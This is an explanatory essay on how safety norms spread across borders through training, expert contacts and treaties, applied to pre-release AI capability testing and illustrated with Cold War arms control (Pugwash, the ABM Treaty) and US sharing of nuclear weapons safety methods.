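# How safety norms spread through training programs and transnational technical communities

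## Safety norms and the ways they can spread

A safety norm is a shared expectation in a profession or organization about how people should do hazardous work, whether or not a law requires it. For example, staff in a laboratory that handles dangerous microbes expect one another to report spills, and would think badly of a colleague who hid one. Political scientists use the term "norm diffusion" when people in one place adopt a norm because it exists in another, and they have traced it in the spread of votes for women and the ban on land mines. In artificial intelligence, funders now pay for courses, fellowships and expert meetings in the hope that the people who attend will take safer habits home.

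A case from November 2026 shows how hard it can be to trace how a practice spread across a border. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of large AI models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which gives guidance on managing the risks of open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. It calls for developers to evaluate such models for dangerous capabilities before release, and to set the warning level lower than for a closed model because nobody can recall the weights once they are out. Several American companies had published plans for tests of this kind from 2023 onward. The idea may have reached Z.AI through the workshops in Paris and Shanghai or the handful of outside reviewers mentioned in the acknowledgements, or through the international scientific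 reports and the Chinese standards body, TC260, cited in the text. It may also have come through none of these, if Z.AI's engineers had read the American documents online long before the Paris workshop.

### What counts as a norm

In *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, Finnemore (2017) uses the standard political science definition of a norm as "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". Because the expectation must be collective, she argues, a norm against commercial cyber espionage began to take shape only when China, Britain and other large economies signed on, not when the United States condemned the practice. She distinguishes norms from principles, which state a goal without specifying who must do what. For example, "AI should be safe" is a principle, while "a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it" could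 be a norm if developers actually expect it of one another.

Legal rules, technical skills and stated opinions are easy to mistake for safety norms. Laws and norms often support each other, but people can ignore a law they do not believe in, as many did with copyright and file sharing, and they can hold to strong professional standards, such as those for good software, that no statute mentions. An engineer may have the technical skill to run a test but see no reason to do so. A stated opinion, such as a signature on a pledge, may not reflect what the signer expects of anyone.

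Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, suggest that outsiders can recognize a norm by looking for justifications. When the United States kept land mines in South Korea, it explained at length why it had to, which would have been unnecessary if no norm against mines had existed. By the same reasoning, if a developer skips a test and feels obliged to say why, that is evidence that a norm exists, even though the developer broke it. Finnemore and Sikkink treat the existence of a norm as separate from behavior, since otherwise nobody could ask whether the norm changes behavior.

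### Four stages of adoption

People can adopt a safety practice to different degrees. They may know of it, accept that they ought to follow it, actually follow it, and work in an institution that requires it, so that the practice continues after they leave. These stages can happen in a different order, since a company can require a test that its engineers think is pointless. The stages can also be far apart, as with testing AI models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer system or helping someone troubleshoot work with a pathogen.

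Knowledge of the methods had reached China by July 2025 at the latest. That month Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, reported tests of 18 models from seven Chinese, American and French developers, covering seven kinds of risk, from cyber offense to self-replication. The laboratory cited earlier work by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models. It ran some of the tests on Inspect, free software from Britain's AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks (now called the AI Security Institute). The tests showed that the laboratory had the skill, but because all 18 models were already available, they did not show a developer holding back a release until the results were in.

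A company can easily declare that it accepts a safety norm. Seventeen Chinese companies, among them Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and five more signed a later version. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI went further in September 2026, asking for binding federal rules that would include evaluation before deployment. Asking for binding rules is probably better evidence of acceptance than signing a pledge, though a large company may also like rules that burden smaller rivals more.

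What companies do is much harder to observe. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offense without publishing the results, so an outsider counting publications would have wrongly concluded that the company signed and then did nothing. It is just as easy to overestimate what companies do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that companies' safety frameworks share many methods but differ in where they set their thresholds and how often they test, so two developers can both truthfully say they test for dangerous capabilities while doing quite different amounts of work. Z.AI's part in writing the November 2026 guidance shows that some of its staff know of the practice and probably accept it, but doesn't show whether the company follows it.

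AI companies set the first safety requirements themselves. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that by November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks for testing and controlling their most capable models before deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's framework, under which the company checks its most advanced models for early signs of high-risk capabilities and uses deeper tests to inform its deployment decisions. State laws later built on what companies were already doing. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's SB 53 as letting developers design their own risk practices but requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the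 American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

The federal government has not made safety testing mandatory. In August 2026 the White House settled on a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In December the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposed a bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), on the grounds that federal law still did not require a risk evaluation before release.

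A study that measures only one of these stages can be badly misleading. For example, a survey after a training course usually measures knowledge and stated acceptance, but the course's funders mostly care about what happens in the laboratory a year later.

### The channels

Experts spread norms across borders when they meet, write together and compare methods. Diplomats call such a meeting a Track II dialogue when it is unofficial and concerns a matter the experts' governments dispute or are not discussing. Training also spreads norms and reaches people earlier in their careers. It ranges from a week's course in laboratory safety to a long fellowship in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Much of it is capacity building, which means funding or teaching that enables people and institutions in another country to do a task themselves.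 Some courses aim at training of trainers, which means the organizers expect graduates to teach others at home. Finnemore gives the example of the United States Telecommunications Training Institute, which teaches foreign officials to manage cyber threats. It has no power to enforce norms, but spreads them by appealing to the officials' professionalism.

Foreign study lasts longer than most training courses and immerses students in the habits of the host country. A returnee is someone who studied or worked abroad and then moved back. Migrants who never move back can also spread safety norms through the former colleagues and employers they stay in touch with.

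Treaties are the usual alternative to spreading norms through people. They bind governments, which must then get laboratories to comply, with varying success. Some of the most heavily used routes depend on neither treaties nor personal contact. Published manuals and software can spread across borders, as Inspect did. National law applies to foreign firms that want to sell in the country, and legislators elsewhere copy it. Customers and accreditors can insist on a standard wherever it came from. Finnemore gives the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary cybersecurity framework, which spread widely partly because adopting it helped companies win the trust of governments and supply chain partners.

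These routes overlap constantly. Experts draft treaties, treaties sometimes fund courses, and instructors hand out manuals in those courses. It seems fair to credit personal contact with spreading a norm only where a document, a law or a customer would not have had the same effect.

### What people can pass on that documents cannot

Safety norms spread partly through tacit knowledge, which cannot be fully written down and which people learn mainly by working together. Tests for dangerous capabilities depend on it more than their published protocols suggest. When a model fails at a hacking task, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have drawn it out, so the tester has to judge when to stop trying. Newcomers learn that judgement fastest by working with someone who has got it wrong before. The know-how is also dual-use, because anyone who can draw a hidden skill out of a model for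 a test can also do so for an attack.

The other part is socialization, which means coming to accept a group's norms through membership in it rather than obeying under pressure or for payment. (Finnemore and Sikkink use the word more broadly when writing about states, to include sanctions and incentives.) They argue that professional training routinely socializes people, teaching doctors to put life first, for example, and soldiers to risk it. Economists at the World Bank resisted antipoverty projects whose benefits they could not quantify, because their training had taught them that such projects were not good economics. This example is a warning that training instills whatever the profession values, which may or may not include safety.

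Finnemore and Sikkink cite experiments in which people made plainly false statements to avoid deviating from their group. A trainee surrounded by safety-minded colleagues may conform in the same way, then conform just as readily to a different group after going home. Researchers cannot distinguish such conformity from real acceptance using evidence collected on the last day of a fellowship.

### Why governments listen to experts

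The most influential account of expert networks comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in some field, and with a claim to knowledge that policymakers need, who share four things:

- values, which give them a reason to act;
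- beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, and so about which policies would help;
- tests of validity, meaning agreed ways of weighing evidence;
- a policy aim, which they pursue because they think it will make people better off.

Haas's definition of an epistemic community excludes some groups that share methods or a policy aim. Economists share methods but no single policy aim, so in his terms they are a profession, though the Keynesians among them might qualify as an epistemic community. An interest group has a policy aim but no shared causal beliefs on which that aim depends. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if the evidence undermines their understanding of causes, but he does not expect this of an interest group. Signing the same pledge does not make companies an epistemic community either.

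Their influence comes from governments' uncertainty. Haas points to technical problems such as damage to the ozone layer, where officials could not say who would gain or lose from a policy. He doubts that governments know their own interests in such cases, as many theories of international relations assume they do. Shocks and crises also create uncertainty, because leaders cannot tell which allies they will need and standing procedures no longer fit. So leaders ask people who seem to understand the problem. These experts explain causes and likely results, which may change what officials take the national interest to be, and they narrow the list of options that anyone considers. If they also take posts in ministries and international agencies, their views can outlast the crisis. *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* (Adler and Haas, 1992) concludes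 that this influence persists mainly through the institutions that the experts help to create. Emanuel Adler's study in the same issue applied the idea to nuclear arms control.

Haas is more open about the limits of experts' influence than some who cite him. He grants that the distribution of power among states strongly affects how much influence experts have. Governments have reacted differently to the same scientific evidence. With international commodity agreements, better knowledge persuaded governments that they had little to gain from cooperating, and the effort collapsed. He also observes that officials sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, which from outside looks the same as expert influence.

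### Three readings of "more through people than through treaties"

The claim that safety norms spread more through people than through treaties can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The claim that safety norms spread through personal contact may be about timing, meaning that contact brought the norm to a country before any treaty did. Dates can settle this if someone has recorded when each laboratory adopted the practice and whom its staff had met. Women's suffrage shows the same pattern. Finnemore and Sikkink report that twenty countries adopted it between 1848 and 1930, each under strong pressure from campaigners at home, and that some 48 more followed in the next twenty years, many without such pressure. No international rule required suffrage when this faster spread began, so campaigners clearly came first. That order does not show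 how much a treaty would have added, or whether a treaty in 1900 would have brought the later adoptions thirty years sooner.

A second reading concerns the size of the effect, which requires evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Haas proposes a demanding method for studying expert networks, which involves identifying the members and their beliefs, tracing what they did, working out which alternatives they closed off, and comparing countries where they were active with countries where they were not, before and after. The effects of treaties need to be tested in the same way. If a treaty works only because trained people carry it out, there may be no sensible way to divide the credit between the treaty and the training.

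The most common error in comparing people who attended a training program with people who didn't is to overlook selection effects. A program can appear to have influenced people who already held its views when they chose it or were chosen for it. Suppose 80 percent of a course's graduates later test their models before release, compared with 50 percent of engineers who never attended. The course seems to have added 30 percentage points, but if 70 percent of the graduates would have run the tests anyway, it added only 10. Countries select themselves too, since a ministry that invites foreign trainers has often already decided on reform. Selection can also hide a program's influence. A program that seeks out the worst laboratories may look useless when they are compared with laboratories that never needed it.

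Comparing the same people before and after a course does not show that the course changed them, because the norm may be spreading regardless, as women's suffrage was after 1930. A better test is to choose among qualified applicants by lottery and compare those admitted with those turned away, or to compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed. Organizers could easily do either whenever they have more good applicants than places.

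Under the third reading, the question is which route changes more behavior per dollar. The route with the larger total effect can do worse on this measure. For example, a workshop might cost $200,000 and change practice at two laboratories, while a treaty might cost $20 million to negotiate and run and change practice at fifty. The treaty has the larger effect, but it costs $400,000 per changed laboratory, compared with $100,000 for the workshop. To make a real comparison, a funder would need full costs, including the salaries that governments pay, and an estimate of effect that is free of selection bias. The cost of the next change also matters more to a funder than the average cost. Another $200,000 will usually buy another workshop, whereas a treaty is hard to buy in increments that small. But the twentieth workshop in the same city may well fill up with people who came to the first.

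## How arms control ideas passed between American and Soviet experts

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which barred both countries from defending their territory against nuclear missiles, except at two sites each. Five years earlier the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had rejected limits on missile defense, telling American officials that defense was moral and offense was not. *The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the change to an argument for such limits that American strategists and scientists developed. Officials in Washington made it the basis for negotiations, it spread to the Soviet Union, and the treaty gave it a lasting form. People often cite this case to show that experts can carry a safety norm into a rival country. But several other pressures also pushed Soviet leaders toward limits, and separating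 their effects takes some work.

### Working out the idea

Most early proposals on nuclear weapons aimed at disarmament. Under the plan Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946, the United States would have placed its atomic weapons production under an international authority, and other countries would have accepted a ban on making the bomb. Arms control had the smaller aim of getting the United States and the Soviet Union, which would remain enemies and keep their weapons, to agree on which weapons to build so that neither had a reason to strike first.

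Americans developed most of the theory of arms control between about 1958 and 1960. Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, had shown how easily a surprise attack could destroy bombers and missiles on the ground. Economists such as Thomas Schelling applied game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent chooses. Physicists who had worked on radar and the atomic bomb knew what the weapons could do, and some had lost faith in defense. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who directed the staff of a 1957 government study of defense, became convinced that nothing could protect the American population in a nuclear war as long as the Soviet Union was willing to match each American effort.

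The American arms control experts knew one another well. Schelling, Wiesner, McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger all took part in a Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control around 1960, according to *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023). They also found readers outside the universities. The journal *Daedalus* devoted its fall 1960 issue to arms control, and an enlarged edition sold out a printing of 20,000 copies.

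Adler describes the arms control experts as several factions that agreed on enough to unite against their rivals. Those rivals included strategists who thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war, and campaigners who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. So an expert network can apparently have influence with less unity than Haas's definition of an epistemic community suggests.

### Why missile defense can make both sides less safe

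The argument that had to reach Moscow was that a modest missile defense is very useful to a country that attacks first but of little use to one that waits for an attack. This is counterintuitive, because a defense seems harmless when it kills nobody.

Suppose, for example, that each side has 1,000 missiles and that a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. The victim would still have 100, enough to wreck the attacker's cities, so neither side attacks. Now suppose one side also has 150 interceptors, each able to stop one missile. If its rival strikes first with all 1,000 missiles, 850 get through, and the interceptors make almost no difference. If the side with interceptors strikes first, its rival has only 100 missiles left to fire back, and the interceptors can stop them all.

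The rival can see this too. To be sure that 100 missiles would still get through after a surprise attack, it needs 250 to survive, so it needs 2,500 missiles instead of 1,000. In this example, 150 interceptors on one side lead the other to build 1,500 more missiles. If both sides have interceptors, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis. The interceptors don't have to work well to have these effects, because a cautious rival will plan as if they did.

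The conclusion depends on what the interceptors protect. If they guard missile silos rather than cities, more missiles survive a surprise attack, and striking first becomes less attractive. In 1969, the United States replaced Sentinel, a planned thin defense of the whole country, with Safeguard, which mainly protected silos. But Safeguard used the same radars and missiles as Sentinel, so a Soviet planner could not be confident that it would remain mainly a defense of silos.

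Many American officers understood the theory correctly and found it odd. If vulnerable missiles make their owner quick to fire, the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles, and should perhaps leave its own cities undefended even if it could defend them. Opponents also had a serious point about accidental war. If one began, a defense might save millions of people, and a treaty against defenses would have given up those lives to make a deliberate attack less likely.

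### How Washington chose it

President Kennedy made Bundy his national security adviser and Wiesner his science adviser. In 1961 his administration set up the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave arms control a permanent staff. In 1963 the administration agreed with the Soviet Union to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, came to believe that each side built more weapons in response to the other's.

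In November 1964 the Soviet army paraded what looked like an interceptor missile, Galosh, and the question of whether to build an American system became urgent. Most of the scientists who took a public position opposed building one. Herman Kahn, a strategist who disagreed with them, estimated that about 90 percent of those who normally spoke in public or advised the government part-time on defense were opposed. Despite this opposition, President Johnson approved the Sentinel system in 1967, and two years later the vice president's tie-breaking vote saved the Safeguard system in the Senate.

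American experts therefore influenced what their government was willing to negotiate more than what it built. Adler stresses that officials selected the experts' theory as the basis for talks with the Soviets. Some of the experts were officials by then, including Kissinger, who had attended the Harvard-MIT seminar and was President Nixon's national security adviser during the negotiations that led to the treaty.

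### Pugwash and the Soviet scientists

The best-known meeting place was the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which the physicist Joseph Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell founded in Britain. The first conference met in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Scientists were supposed to attend as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The smaller meetings that followed included the Dartmouth Conferences, which began in 1959, and a Soviet-American study group under the chemist Paul Doty, which met for ten years from 1965.

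Governments on both sides bent the rule that Pugwash participants attend as individuals. In *Article Review Forum No. 852*, a set of reviews of new histories of Pugwash, Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note that some American delegates kept in close touch with the White House, partly because this made them more interesting to the Soviets. In the early 1960s the State Department barred advisers to its arms control agency from holding separate talks with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's name. Communist governments controlled their delegations far more tightly.

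American experts were slow to persuade their Soviet counterparts. At a conference of experts in Geneva in 1958, the Western scientists often said they expected to win the other side over by logic. RAND analysts concluded in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners had no interest in the technical approach to arms control. At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, two American scientists, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on how missile defense would affect the arms race. The Soviet participants did not at first accept that two countries should stay safe by leaving each other able to retaliate, and Evangelista and colleagues recount that the Americans had to work hard to persuade them. Kosygin's outburst came three years after Udaipur, so whatever the Soviet scientists had learned by then had not yet changed their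 government's position.

The physicist Frank von Hippel, in Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), credits Soviet scientists with helping to bring about the treaty. A September 1972 report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences partly supports this. In it, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, reviewed the movement's first fifteen years. Evangelista, who found the report in the Academy's archive, quotes it as saying that the meetings mattered because they brought together people who knew the problems well and could inform their governments unofficially. Millionshchikov listed six agreements he thought had grown out of Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty, the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

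Millionshchikov was asking the state for continued support, so he had a strong reason to exaggerate, and six treaties in fifteen years is a large claim. His account of how the meetings worked is more believable than his list of treaties. Kubbig (1998), using records that earlier historians had not examined systematically, likewise finds that Pugwash was an important forum for communication, including during the Vietnam War, but that its influence had clear limits.

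### When Soviet leaders listened

The fullest study of the Soviet side is *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. It draws on Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers in both countries, and covers Soviet decisions on nuclear testing, missile defense and conventional forces from Khrushchev to the early Yeltsin years. Evangelista concludes that foreign scientists and their Soviet partners were at times crucial. They supplied a closed society with information and ideas, and strengthened the case for moderate responses over hard-line ones.

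How much the scientists achieved depended heavily on the Soviet leader. In 1961 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged Khrushchev not to resume nuclear tests. Khrushchev publicly told him to leave politics to the politicians, and the tests went ahead. Two years later Khrushchev agreed to a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. The scientists' main success under Brezhnev was the ABM Treaty.

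Their influence was probably greatest under Gorbachev. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shield the United States with weapons partly based in space. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US Scientists Helped End the Cold War Nuclear Arms Race* describes the work of a committee of Soviet scientists that the physicist Evgeny Velikhov organized in response. Studies led by Roald Sagdeev, Velikhov's deputy and later his successor, recommended that the Soviet Union not copy SDI but rely on much cheaper ways of defeating it.

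American visitors advised Soviet officials on American politics. The Soviets were refusing to cut missiles until Washington gave up SDI. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists argued that they had this backwards, because once both sides were cutting missiles, Americans would see no reason to pay for SDI. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand for limits on SDI as a condition for removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and a treaty followed that December. Stone was one of several people, including Sakharov, who had pressed this view.

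Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 without waiting for the United States. Abrams (2001) writes in a review of Evangelista's book that the idea came at least in part from scientists and physicians working across borders, not from creative thinking in the Soviet defense and foreign ministries.

Evangelista attributes much of this to how each country treated its scientists. Soviet leaders respected eminent scientists and received them in person, whereas American scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention. A Soviet scientist could change policy quickly by convincing the general secretary, but had almost no other way to influence it if that failed. After 1989 Soviet politics opened up, and campaigners could speak much more freely but found it harder to get their proposals carried out, because a leader's agreement was no longer enough.

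Disputes over the Vietnam War, the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, and the persecution of Sakharov also disrupted contacts between the experts. These contacts could survive and prove useful much later. According to *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on American and Russian cooperation in the 1990s, ties made before the Cold War ended were among the main reasons joint programs between weapons laboratories started well. The scientists' influence later faded as the Russians lost funding and bureaucratic interests widened the divisions among them.

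### How China acquired arms control experts

China had few specialists when it began to take part in international arms control negotiations. Chinese scientists had gone to early Pugwash meetings, but under strict political control. In 1980 China joined the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and soon needed people who could discuss verification and test yields with foreign counterparts. Unofficial contacts multiplied in the same years. Chinese weapons physicists began to meet a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, and a school that Italian members of Pugwash had founded in 1966 held many seminars in China. The foreign ministry set up a separate arms control department in 1997.

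Foreign contact clearly helped to create a profession, but this does not show what its members believed. Johnston, in *Social States* (2008), examined Chinese diplomats in four security forums between 1980 and 2000. China suited the question, as a review also titled *Social States* (2012) explains, because it was a relative novice in such institutions. Johnston separates three ways in which a group can change a newcomer:

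- mimicking, when newcomers copy what others do because they are unsure how to behave;
- social influence, when they go along with the group to win approval or avoid embarrassment;
- persuasion, when they change their minds.

Johnston concludes that China took on more cooperative commitments, including some that constrained it, because of this growing social contact. In another review, Foot highlights his argument that people can behave as a group expects without changing their beliefs. Johnston also writes about individuals and small groups inside the state, so even if a diplomat in Geneva was persuaded, we can infer little about the army in Beijing.

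China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It had carried out about 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would leave Chinese weapons designers permanently short of data. That makes the signature hard to explain as a simple military gain. It is much easier to explain by a wish not to be seen wrecking a popular treaty, which requires no change of belief.

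Commitments made to win approval should weaken when approval matters less. China's later conduct is consistent with this but does not prove it. *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* describes Beijing's continued resistance to bilateral arms control talks with the United States and cites a 2023 US Defense Department report that found China's nuclear modernization far exceeded its efforts of a decade earlier. The diplomats may have sincerely changed their minds but lost the argument at home. China's leaders may also have decided, regardless of their diplomats' views, that a larger American lead in missile defense or precision weapons called for a larger arsenal.

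Evangelista doubts that the Soviet experience transfers easily to China. Soviet and American scientists met so rarely that each meeting was especially valuable, while Chinese and American experts have had many other ways to talk. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the access to leaders that Velikhov had.

### Whether the experts made the difference

Soviet leaders had reasons to sign the ABM Treaty that were unrelated to Pugwash, several of which Adler himself lists. They thought the Americans were well ahead in technology, and they knew that missiles carrying several warheads were coming. They had recently reached parity with the United States and wanted to make it official. They also wanted better relations with the West and money for the civilian economy.

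Cost and parity explain why Moscow wanted an agreement, but they explain less well why it wanted to limit defenses. Interceptors were already expensive in 1967, when Kosygin refused to discuss limiting them, yet by the end of 1970 his government was proposing a treaty on missile defense alone. Adler attributes the change to Soviet experts and officials coming to accept the American argument.

A simpler explanation fits the dates equally well. Between those two years the United States decided to build Safeguard, and a Soviet planner who had never heard of Schelling could have wanted to stop a system that was likely to be better than Galosh. Choosing between the explanations would require knowing which argument Soviet leaders used among themselves, and the available records show this only in part.

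*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if the talks had any effect, they made Soviet negotiators eager for a deal and willing to propose extensive limits on missile defense. It also suggests that the talks were not necessary for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because the bargaining itself might have brought the Soviets to the same position. On this view, the experts affected the treaty's content and perhaps how quickly it was reached.

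A more sceptical view is that governments pick the experts who suit them. There is plenty of evidence that they try. Moscow and Beijing chose who could travel, and Kennedy hired advisers whose views he already knew. Adler accepts this, since selection by officials is one of the steps in his account. But leaders can only choose among ideas that someone has presented to them, and Soviet officials were unlikely to request the argument against missile defense. Their scientists went abroad under state control and came home with a view that contradicted the premier's, so the state was probably not just hearing its own opinion repeated. The objection is stronger for the officials' later decision to listen, since they could have ignored the scientists in 1970 as easily as Khrushchev ignored Sakharov.

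The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel, writing in the 1990s, emphasized access to leaders. He traced Gorbachev's foreign policy to IMEMO, a Moscow research institute with ties to two of Gorbachev's closest advisers, Aleksandr Yakovlev and Yevgeny Primakov. Many of the ideas already existed there in the 1960s, but Soviet institutions kept them from the leadership. They reached it in the 1980s, when foreign policy was in deeper trouble and a new leader was looking for alternatives. If Checkel is right, twenty more years of conferences might not have changed Soviet policy under a different general secretary.

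His account explains when ideas took effect better than where they came from. Gorbachev could act quickly partly because people around him had spent years working out what to do, some of them in conversation with foreigners. Cost made Sagdeev's advice on SDI attractive, for instance, but somebody first had to establish that cheap countermeasures would work. The benefit of funding such contacts may arrive decades later or not at all, and it depends on political events that no funder controls.

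The ABM Treaty is evidence that both experts and treaties mattered. Experts supplied its central idea, and some of them helped to negotiate it. The treaty then went beyond what conversation could do by binding generals who had never accepted the theory, setting limits that each side could check by satellite, and creating a standing commission where the two governments took their complaints. In China, by contrast, seats in treaty negotiations came early and helped to create the experts.

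The ABM Treaty still depended on people who believed in its logic. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) contrasts the approach of the 1960s Cambridge community at Harvard and MIT with that of the Reagan administration and its successors, and with a more recent preference for freedom of action over predictability and arms control. By the time the United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, few senior officials in Washington still thought that a defense against missiles could make the country less safe.

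## How weapons engineers shared nuclear safety methods

The argument against missile defense could spread from Washington to Moscow through conversation, because listeners only had to understand it. Engineers who protect nuclear weapons against theft, accident and unauthorized use have a harder time teaching their methods. Some are as easy to describe as a padlock, but others take years of practice, and explaining them to a foreigner may reveal how a weapon works or how to defeat its safeguards. Nuclear rivals still have a reason to share these methods, since a stolen warhead endangers everyone.

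The United States sometimes shared nuclear safety methods with its rivals and sometimes didn't. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this depended on how complex the method was and whether the two countries' engineers had worked together before.

### Simple and complex methods

Putting a lock on a nuclear weapon and having political leaders keep the code is a simple safety method that engineers can pass on as an idea. If an American explains it, a Soviet engineer can go home and design such a lock without showing it to anybody.

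A complex method depends on tacit knowledge, so engineers from both sides have to work on it together, usually many times. They also have to discuss their own equipment, and this may reveal which of the receiving side's weapons are badly protected and where the helping side's safeguards are weak. Engineers are more likely to accept this risk with people they already know from less sensitive work.

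Ding compares four cases on these two factors:

| | Little earlier technical cooperation | Substantial technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple method** | Soviet Union, 1961–63: shared | No case among the four |
| **Complex method** | China, 1990–99: not shared; Pakistan, 1998–2003: not shared | Russia, 1994–2007: shared |

The theory predicts failure only where the method is complex and the engineers do not know each other, and both failures meet those conditions. But Ding chose the cases, and the United States is the possible supplier in all of them, so they are weak evidence of how other nuclear powers behave. With so few cases, any other way that China and Pakistan differed from Russia could explain the pattern equally well.

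### Coded locks and the Soviet Union

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. In the early 1960s, American nuclear weapons were spread across bases in Europe, and some were assigned to allied forces. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a disturbed individual might fire one. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision that June to buy locks for all the weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American troops. Kennedy was acting on a memorandum from his science adviser, Wiesner.

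American officials and scientists also explained the locks to the Soviet Union in a speech, at a meeting and at Pugwash. The two governments had almost no history of working together on weapons safety, and in October 1962 they came close to war over Cuba. The United States still shared this simple safety idea, which is the best evidence in the four cases that sharing depends on the type of technology as well as on political relations.

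It is harder to show that the Soviets used what they heard. Their leaders already had strong reasons to keep weapons from rebellious officers, and the Cuban missile crisis had just shown how much could go wrong. If Soviet engineers later built similar locks, they may have learned only that the Americans thought locks were worth having.

### Pakistan and Russia

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that terrorists might steal one of its weapons. The United States helped with training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites but did not supply coded locks. Some Pakistanis feared that an American device might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. This fear fits Ding's point about exposing weaknesses. But Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and American officials had legal and political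 reasons to avoid helping its weapons program, regardless of how the two countries' engineers regarded one another.

Cooperation with Russia went much deeper. Pregenzer (2011), in *Technical Cooperation in U.S.–China Relations*, describes the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, an agreement that the United States and Russia signed in 1994 and extended in 2000. Its projects covered warhead safety in storage, responses to accidents, and seals that show whether anyone has tampered with a container. In one project, engineers at a Russian institute used only Russian technology to build a system that tracked warheads in storage and in transit. Experts from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, evaluated the design and test results with them. The Americans could therefore contribute their experience without putting American hardware near Russian warheads.

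The agreement expired in 2005. Some work continued, but the tracking project ended in December 2008, just short of its planned full test. After 2014, Russia declined further American help with nuclear security. The Stanley Center, an American foundation, attributes this to the conflict in Ukraine and to long-standing Russian resentment of an unequal relationship. Familiarity may be necessary for sharing complex methods, but it clearly isn't enough to protect the work from politics, since the engineers had by then worked together for two decades.

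### The friendships behind the Chinese exchange

Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, gives the fullest account of the Chinese case. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) traces contacts between the American and Chinese laboratories partly to Copenhagen in 1964, when the American physicist Ray Nix and the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia were young researchers in the same group there. Nix went on to Los Alamos and Yang to Fudan University in Shanghai, but they stayed in touch. In July 1978, Yang visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation and gave a talk about the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword.

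Yang had close ties to China's nuclear weapons program, but few people in either country knew about them until a Chinese magazine published an obituary in 2022. One of the program's founders had nominated him for the Copenhagen fellowship. His friendship with Nix seems to have been genuine, but the Chinese state had helped make it possible.

Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, in 1982. The Chinese asked Agnew for help with permissive action links, and Agnew took the request to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

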